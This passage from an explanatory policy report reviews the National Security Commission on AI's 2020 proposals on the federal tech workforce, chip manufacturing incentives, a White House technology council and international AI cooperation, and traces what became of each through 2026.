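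These measures built on two larger ideas from July. The first was a US Digital Service Academy, a free university for future civil servants. Students would study technical subjects, spend their summers at companies and agencies, and owe five years of government work. The academy would start with a class of 500, close to the combined output of the two scholarship programs. The Commission also cited the example of the military academies, which supply 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers and an outsized share of senior leaders, and whose graduates share a professional culture. It thought scholarship students scattered across agencies lacked the common purpose needed to change how government works.

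The academy would also be expensive and slow to produce graduates. The requested $40 million covered only two years of administration, not land or buildings. Classes would begin in the third year and the first students would graduate in the sixth or seventh, so the Commission expected no graduates before 2028 even if Congress acted quickly. No such academy had opened by 2026, and one authorized now would produce its first graduates in the early 2030s on the same timetable.

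The second idea was a National Reserve Digital Corps, for experts who wanted to help the government without leaving their jobs. Members would work at least 38 days a year, like military reservists, and the law would protect their regular jobs. Small teams under the White House budget office would take on projects for agencies. In the Commission's example, four reservists spend 14 days improving a health agency's database while two others train its staff. Members could receive up to $50,000 for training or student loans, and the corps would start with $16 million over two years.

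Six or seven reservists, each working 38 days a year, would match the working time of one full-time employee. They would be most useful for short, well-defined jobs and advice, and the Commission agreed that they could not replace permanent staff. Members of Congress introduced bills to create the corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law. The Army adopted a much smaller version in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in a unit called Detachment 201.

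### Educating the wider workforce

Most of the money in Tab 3 would go to education outside government. NSCAI's funding table lists about $45 million for the government's workforce and about $11 billion for education, although the largest education item covers several years.

That item was a second National Defense Education Act. Congress passed the original in 1958, and it paid for a large expansion of science and mathematics education. The new act would fund 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships over five years, following a proposal from a Council on Foreign Relations task force. Each award would cost $70,000 a year, including a $25,000 living allowance:

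- 25,000 undergraduates for four years: $7 billion
- 5,000 graduate students for three years: $1.05 billion

Together these make up the full $8.05 billion, which excludes the research posts for recent PhD graduates. The number of posts is 500 in the report's summary, but the figure in the detailed chapter is 1,000 two-year posts at a total of $175 million, or $175,000 each. A quarter of the scholarships would go to AI and related fields, and a quarter of all the awards would go to students from underrepresented groups. The act was much broader than the AI scholarship for service, since it covered all of science and engineering and the Commission did not require recipients to work for the government.

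Teaching more students also requires more teachers. The number of US bachelor's degrees in computer science rose by 74 percent from 2009 to 2015, while 18 percent of the openings for permanent faculty in one survey went unfilled. One study found that 221 AI professors left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, 40 of them in 2018. The Commission proposed $15 million in fellowships to keep recently tenured professors at universities, separate from its awards for leading researchers. The fellowships could help a university offer interesting work, but they would hardly match company salaries. Another $30 million would help at least 150 community colleges buy equipment and develop AI courses, and $2 million would pay for 340 government internships.

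The Commission supported $2.7 billion for career and technical education to help workers whose jobs AI might change. The President had already requested this amount for fiscal year 2021, up from $1.9 billion, and states could spend it on many subjects besides AI. Congress provided about $2 billion. It also did not pass the second education act under that name, although the CHIPS and Science Act authorized more money for science education through NSF.

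The last two proposals concerned microelectronics, the design and manufacture of chips. The Pentagon needs specialized chips, including ones that withstand radiation in space or near a nuclear explosion, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of world demand. It also needs engineers who can obtain security clearances, but in 2015, foreign-born students of electrical and computer engineering at American universities outnumbered Americans by nearly 45,000.

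The Commission proposed a national scholarship program that would produce about 750 chip engineers a year for $60 million, or $80,000 per graduate. It also wanted to extend to five technical areas a partnership among a Navy research center, universities and companies. That would cost about $122 million a year for 455 graduates, or roughly $269,000 each. The partnership money would also pay for research and faculty time, so the two programs are not direct alternatives. The partnership grew into a Purdue-led program called SCALE. In 2022 Congress gave NSF $200 million over five years to train semiconductor workers, alongside its much larger subsidies for chip factories.

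### Pay, clearances and tools

All these programs would increase the supply of trained people, but graduates do not help the government if they turn down its jobs or soon leave. The Commission itself wrote that government salaries could not compete with private ones, that many engineering students could not readily get security clearances, and that experts would quit if they lacked modern software.

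The Commission's answer on security clearances was practical. Academy and reserve scholarship students would begin the process while still at college, and much of the work of modernizing government is unclassified anyway. The digital ecosystem in Tab 1 would give researchers in the security agencies better access to data and software. The Commission's answer on pay was weaker. Reservists and exchange staff could keep their private salaries, but academy graduates would start at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. The Commission relied partly on patriotism and the appeal of the work. Its interviews suggested that many experts would serve part-time, but that is weaker evidence that they would accept lower pay for a whole career.

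Events since 2025 have added job security to the list. In January 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, into the US DOGE Service, and dozens of its staff lost their jobs or resigned within weeks. In March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a unit that built software with other agencies. Most of the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a similar team at the Pentagon, resigned that spring. The government had already recruited these people, so a larger supply of graduates would not have kept them.

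In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The expected salaries, roughly $150,000 to $200,000, went much further on pay than anything in Tab 3. But the Commission considered the government's main problem to be the lack of long technical careers, which two-year terms do not offer.

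## Chips, a White House technology council and work with allies

Trained staff would still need hardware that the United States largely bought from abroad and technologies that no single department controlled. Tab 4 of the October report covers both, and Tab 5 covers cooperation with other countries.

### Paying companies to make chips at home

AI systems need large numbers of advanced processors. American companies were strong in designing them, but NSCAI found that the country was losing ground in manufacturing, packaging and testing. It feared that the military could lose access to chips it trusted. Its immediate worry was Intel, the last American company trying to make the most advanced chips. In July 2020, Intel announced that its next generation of chips would be delayed from 2021 to at least 2022, and it was considering paying a foreign company to make them.

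If Intel stopped making chips, the country would lose both Intel's output and a place for engineers to learn, since much of the skill in chipmaking is practical knowledge that they pick up in working factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, had just announced a factory in Arizona that would need the same kind of engineers.

The obstacle was cost. The Commission relied on a study by Boston Consulting Group and the chip industry's trade association, which had a stake in the findings. The study estimated that a factory cost 30 percent more to build and run over ten years in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and that government incentives explained 40 to 70 percent of the difference. For example, if a factory cost $20 billion over ten years in Taiwan, it would cost $26 billion in the United States, and incentives would account for $2.4 billion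 to $4.2 billion of the difference.

To close the gap, the Commission proposed passing and fully funding the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to support chip research, advanced packaging and new factories. It also proposed a refundable tax credit of 40 percent on chip-making equipment and facilities through 2024, falling to 30 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Because the credit was refundable, the government would pay a company any part of it that exceeded the company's tax bill, which matters for a new factory that has not yet made a profit.

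Congress later adopted both ideas on different terms. It authorized the main CHIPS programs in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 but did not fund them. Nineteen months later, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers. It also created a 25 percent tax credit, which companies can take as a cash payment. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for property that enters service in 2026 or later.

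If $10 billion of the American factory's cost went on eligible buildings and equipment, and the company claimed the credit when the factory opened, it would receive:

| Year the factory opens | Commission's proposal | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2026 | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion |

The Commission's 40 percent credit would have covered nearly all the disadvantage due to incentives, even on the high estimate, but only for companies that moved very fast. A leading-edge factory takes several years to build. TSMC started work in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, so a company that waited for the law to pass would probably have missed the top rate. The enacted credit began lower and rose, which favors later projects, but construction has to start by the end of 2026, a deadline the 2025 law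 did not change.

Neither measure covers the rest of the cost gap. The Commission warned that tax breaks and research money would not be enough without skilled workers and local suppliers, so Tab 3 included scholarships for chip engineers. It is also hard to say how much the subsidies changed, since TSMC announced its first Arizona factory before Congress had provided any. Intel remained a manufacturer, and in August 2025 the government converted support it had promised the company into a stake of about 10 percent. The Commission's proposals for bringing industry back to the United States had favored loans and other financing that did not change who owned the companies.

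### Supply chains, biotechnology and quantum computing

Supply-chain risks extended beyond chips. The number of China-based companies in the Pentagon's supplier base had grown by 420 percent in a decade, to 655, and officials often could not trace where components came from. The Commission wanted better trade statistics, a unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to study gaps in production, and stress tests like those that banks have undergone since the 2008 financial crisis. A supply-chain stress test compares the time a supplier needs to recover from a disruption with the time its customers can last on their stocks. If a flooded plant needs 20 weeks to recover and its customers have enough stock for 12, they face eight weeks of shortage. A company that finds such a gap can hold more stock or find a second supplier.

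The Commission also wanted a single team to help companies move production to the United States or allied countries. It modeled the team on a Taiwanese office that had helped bring home $33 billion of economic activity since 2019. The Commerce Department opened a Supply Chain Center in 2023 to look for weak points, and in 2025 President Trump created an Investment Accelerator to guide large investors through federal rules. It is unclear whether any agency has run the company-level stress tests.

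In biotechnology, the Commission worried mainly about data. AI can help find which genes go with which traits, but it needs to compare many people's genomes. The cost of sequencing a genome had fallen from about $50 million in 2003 to under $600. China has more people, and its government can compel them to give samples, so the Commission expected the United States to lose any competition decided by the quantity of data. It proposed expanding secure collections such as All of Us, a federal project to gather health data from a million volunteers, and funding AI methods that need fewer samples or can work on encrypted data. It also wanted the national biodefense strategy to cover human enhancement as well as disease. The evidence for this was weak, because the estimates it cited for how far genetic changes could raise intelligence ranged from one standard deviation to more than 100.

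The Commission also proposed a public campaign against BGI, China's largest genetics company. BGI ran China's national gene bank, had used military supercomputers, and had sold 35 million COVID-19 test kits to 180 countries. The Commission suspected that BGI might be gathering DNA for the Chinese government, "wittingly or unwittingly", but did not show that it was. Congress later restricted federal purchases from biotechnology "companies of concern" in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Early drafts named BGI, while the final text covers biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which included BGI when the law passed. Congress had created a National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which in April 2025 called for at least $15 billion in new spending over five years.

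Shared disease monitoring has weakened since the Commission made its recommendations. The Commission wanted governments, including China's, to pool health data so that AI could spot outbreaks early. It suggested building on STOP Spillover, a $100 million program of the US Agency for International Development. The Trump administration closed that agency in 2025 and completed the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

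The Commission was more cautious about quantum computing. Quantum computers store information in quantum states, which in theory lets them solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, much faster than ordinary machines. Reliable ones did not yet exist, and the Commission doubted that they would replace ordinary computers. It wanted the government to announce which uses it would pay for, give researchers access to quantum machines through the proposed National AI Research Resource, and offer tax credits and loan guarantees for building the machines domestically. In 2022 Congress authorized a separate Department of Energy program for access to quantum machines. In 2024 DARPA began testing whether any company's design could be useful by 2033, which gives firms a public target for building a machine rather than for using it. The 2022 semiconductor tax credit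 has no quantum provision. Quantum computers also threaten encryption, and in August 2024 NIST issued its first standards designed to resist quantum attack.

### A council chaired by the Vice President

Decisions about these technologies cut across the White House. If officials propose banning a chip sale to China, the National Security Council sees a way to slow a rival, the National Economic Council sees lost revenue, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy may see less money for research. Each has its own staff and its own route to the President, who has to reconcile their advice. The Commission compared five ways to fix this:

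| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the National Security Council | Largest staff, and long practice at moving the government | Would treat economic questions mainly as threats |
| Strengthen the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Knows research and plans for the long term | Mostly advises, with little say over security or the economy |
| Strengthen the National Economic Council | Understands business and the costs of intervention | Has no strong process for directing agencies |
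| Create a Technology Competitiveness Council | Could weigh all three concerns together | Needs a Vice President willing to run it |
| Appoint a technology envoy | Cheap, and free to join any meeting | Has no power beyond personal access |

The Commission chose the new council, arguing that only the President, or the Vice President acting for him, could settle a dispute between cabinet secretaries, and that whoever drafts the options shapes the decision. The Vice President would therefore chair the council, and an Assistant to the President, the highest rank of White House staff, would run it day to day. Tab 5 refers to a "Technology Leadership Council", but a footnote there points back to Tab 4, so the two names mean the same body.

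The obvious objection to the technology council is that it would duplicate existing councils, since its members would be largely the same officials. The Commission replied that the new council would settle conflicts among the others, not replace them. Yet it also wrote that they "must cede elements of their portfolios", which is likely to cause the rivalry it hoped to end. Under the Commission's smaller staffing option, the council would have had fewer than five staff and relied on those same organizations for most of the work. The Commission admitted that the proposal made sense only if the President cared enough to enforce it.

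Breaking Defense (2020) traced the technology council's design to the National Space Council, which Vice President Mike Pence then chaired. The space council had the same weakness, because presidents had left it unused from 1993 to 2017.

The Commission also wanted a comprehensive technology strategy. The White House released one on October 15, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Releases Report on Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). That was two days after the Commission submitted its recommendations, so officials are very unlikely to have written it in response.

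Later presidents chose options that the Commission had ranked lower. In 2021 President Biden gave the science office's director a seat in the cabinet and appointed a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, close to the first option in the table. In 2023 he added a White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff, but it covered only AI, and Trump revoked the order that created it in January 2025. Trump then named the investor David Sacks as his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post much like the envoy. Presidents can create such posts quickly, but the posts easily disappear when a president or an adviser leaves.

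### A coalition of coalitions

By 2020 almost every large international organization had an AI initiative. The Commission advised the State Department to work through the existing groups, choosing the best one for each purpose, rather than found a single new organization. This approach, which the Commission called a "coalition of coalitions", would save years of negotiation and credit allies for what they had already built.

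The approach depends on choosing well, and the Commission's ranking was not very selective, with 12 of its 29 entries in the top tier. One of these was the D10, a British idea for ten democracies to find alternatives to Chinese 5G equipment, but it never became a lasting organization. The G7, the group of large democratic economies, was in the second tier, but in 2023 it produced a code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization in the third tier, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which the United States signed in September 2024. The Global Partnership on AI and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, both in the top tier, formed a partnership in 2024.

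The Commission wanted one new grouping, a Digital Coalition of democracies, companies and civil society, starting with a summit in Washington. The Commission held its own Global Emerging Technology Summit there in July 2021, a few months before it closed. Biden's Summit for Democracy that December brought together many of the same governments, but it was about democracy in general.

Technical standards were a more practical concern. These are the agreed specifications that let products from different companies work together, and a company whose patented method becomes the standard can collect royalties from its rivals. Between 2011 and 2020, China increased the number of committee secretariats it held by 73 percent at the International Organization for Standardization and by 67 percent at its electrical counterpart, while the American number fell. These figures measure participation, not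 whether Chinese proposals won. The Commission wanted to keep industry in charge but give it more help:

- a presidential order setting up a task force to share security concerns with companies
- at least ten full-time government staff, five of them at NIST
- $1 million a year in grants so that smaller AI companies could attend meetings
- a center, paid for by industry, to share research and good practice

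In 2023 the Biden administration published a national standards strategy, and in 2024 NIST funded a Standardization Center of Excellence run by ASTM International, a standards organization. The center has the same name and purpose as the one the Commission proposed, although the government funded this one. It is unclear whether the small-company grants ever began.

### NATO and the Key Considerations

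NATO's members were adopting AI at different speeds. If American forces relied on systems that their allies could not connect to or did not trust, fighting together would become harder. The Commission asked the State and Defense Departments to lend experts to NATO, help it share data from exercises, and support a central AI hub with its own chief data officer.

It also used NATO to put its own work on ethics into practice. The "Key Considerations" in its July memo listed 32 practices. The Commission could not impose them on anyone, so it asked the two secretaries to issue a joint memorandum urging their staff to promote the practices among allies, with priority for three of them:

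1. Common documentation would record where a system's data came from and what the system is for, so that one country could judge whether another's tool was safe for its own use.
2. Testing of combined systems would look for failures that appear only when several AI systems interact, such as drones from two countries sharing the same airspace.
3. Protection against attack would cover attempts to fool a system with altered inputs or to corrupt its training data.

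These are engineering practices, so they are easier to check than a promise to be responsible. But the Commission conceded that getting 30 countries to agree even on documentation would be difficult.

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, and in 2022 it set up a review board to turn them into practical standards. This is close to what the Commission wanted, but NATO staff had told the Commission in 2020 that they already expected to have a strategy the following year. In 2025 NATO bought an AI system for military planning from the American company Palantir. A shared product helps allied headquarters work together but does not let one country check AI that another has built.

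### Agreements with Asia and Europe

Outside NATO, the Commission wanted formal agreements on military AI with Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam. It also proposed a US-India Strategic Tech Alliance and regular cabinet-level dialogue with the European Union.

As an agenda for such talks, the Commission drew up a Blueprint for AI Cooperation, a list of possible projects in eight areas: defense, standards, joint research, data sharing, rules for innovation, talent, disinformation and uses that benefit humanity. Officials would pick what suited each partner. One suggestion was a joint fund to invest in young companies, and another was research on encrypted data that scientists in several countries could analyze without seeing the contents. The Commission thought that an agreement to share data for one purpose, such as fighting a pandemic, had a better chance than a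 general treaty. One item in the Blueprint moved quickly for diplomacy, with the Netherlands and Japan both tightening their controls on exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023.

The Commission based much of this on shared democratic values, but its list of partners included Vietnam, a one-party communist state. Vietnam made the list because it also wanted to limit Chinese power in the region. That may be enough for a defense agreement, but sharing personal data is harder because each side has to accept the other's laws, and even democracies disagree about those. In July 2020, three months before the report, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans. A replacement did not take effect until 2023.

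The United States reached most of the agreements piecemeal. Australia began work on military AI with the United States and Britain under the AUKUS pact of 2021. Japan agreed in 2023 to joint research on AI for military drones. In October 2025, Japan and South Korea each signed a broader technology agreement that includes AI. Vietnam raised its relations with the United States to the highest level in 2023, with more emphasis on chips than on defense AI.

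The Commission had hoped the dialogue with Europe would bring American and European regulations closer together. The dialogue became the Trade and Technology Council, which first met in September 2021. The council agreed on a roadmap for trustworthy AI and let officials compare export controls. Its sixth meeting, in April 2024, was the last before Trump returned to office, and his administration did not revive it in 2025. The two sides fought over European regulation of American technology companies, and in December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write those rules, from entering the United States.

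The Commission's idea came closest to being realized with India. In January 2023 the two governments launched an initiative on critical and emerging technology, led by their national security advisers and covering AI, chips and defense. Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi renamed it TRUST in February 2025. By August, Trump had imposed tariffs of 50 percent on many Indian goods, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil, and in September he put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers. Indians receive more than 70 percent of those visas, a figure the Commission had cited as a reason for closer ties. The two countries continued to cooperate on technology despite the dispute, and the penalty tariff ended in February 2026.

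That same month India joined Pax Silica, a group the State Department had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and computing power for AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies with money and energy to offer. It resembles the small, practical coalitions that the Commission recommended, except that its members don't have to be democracies.
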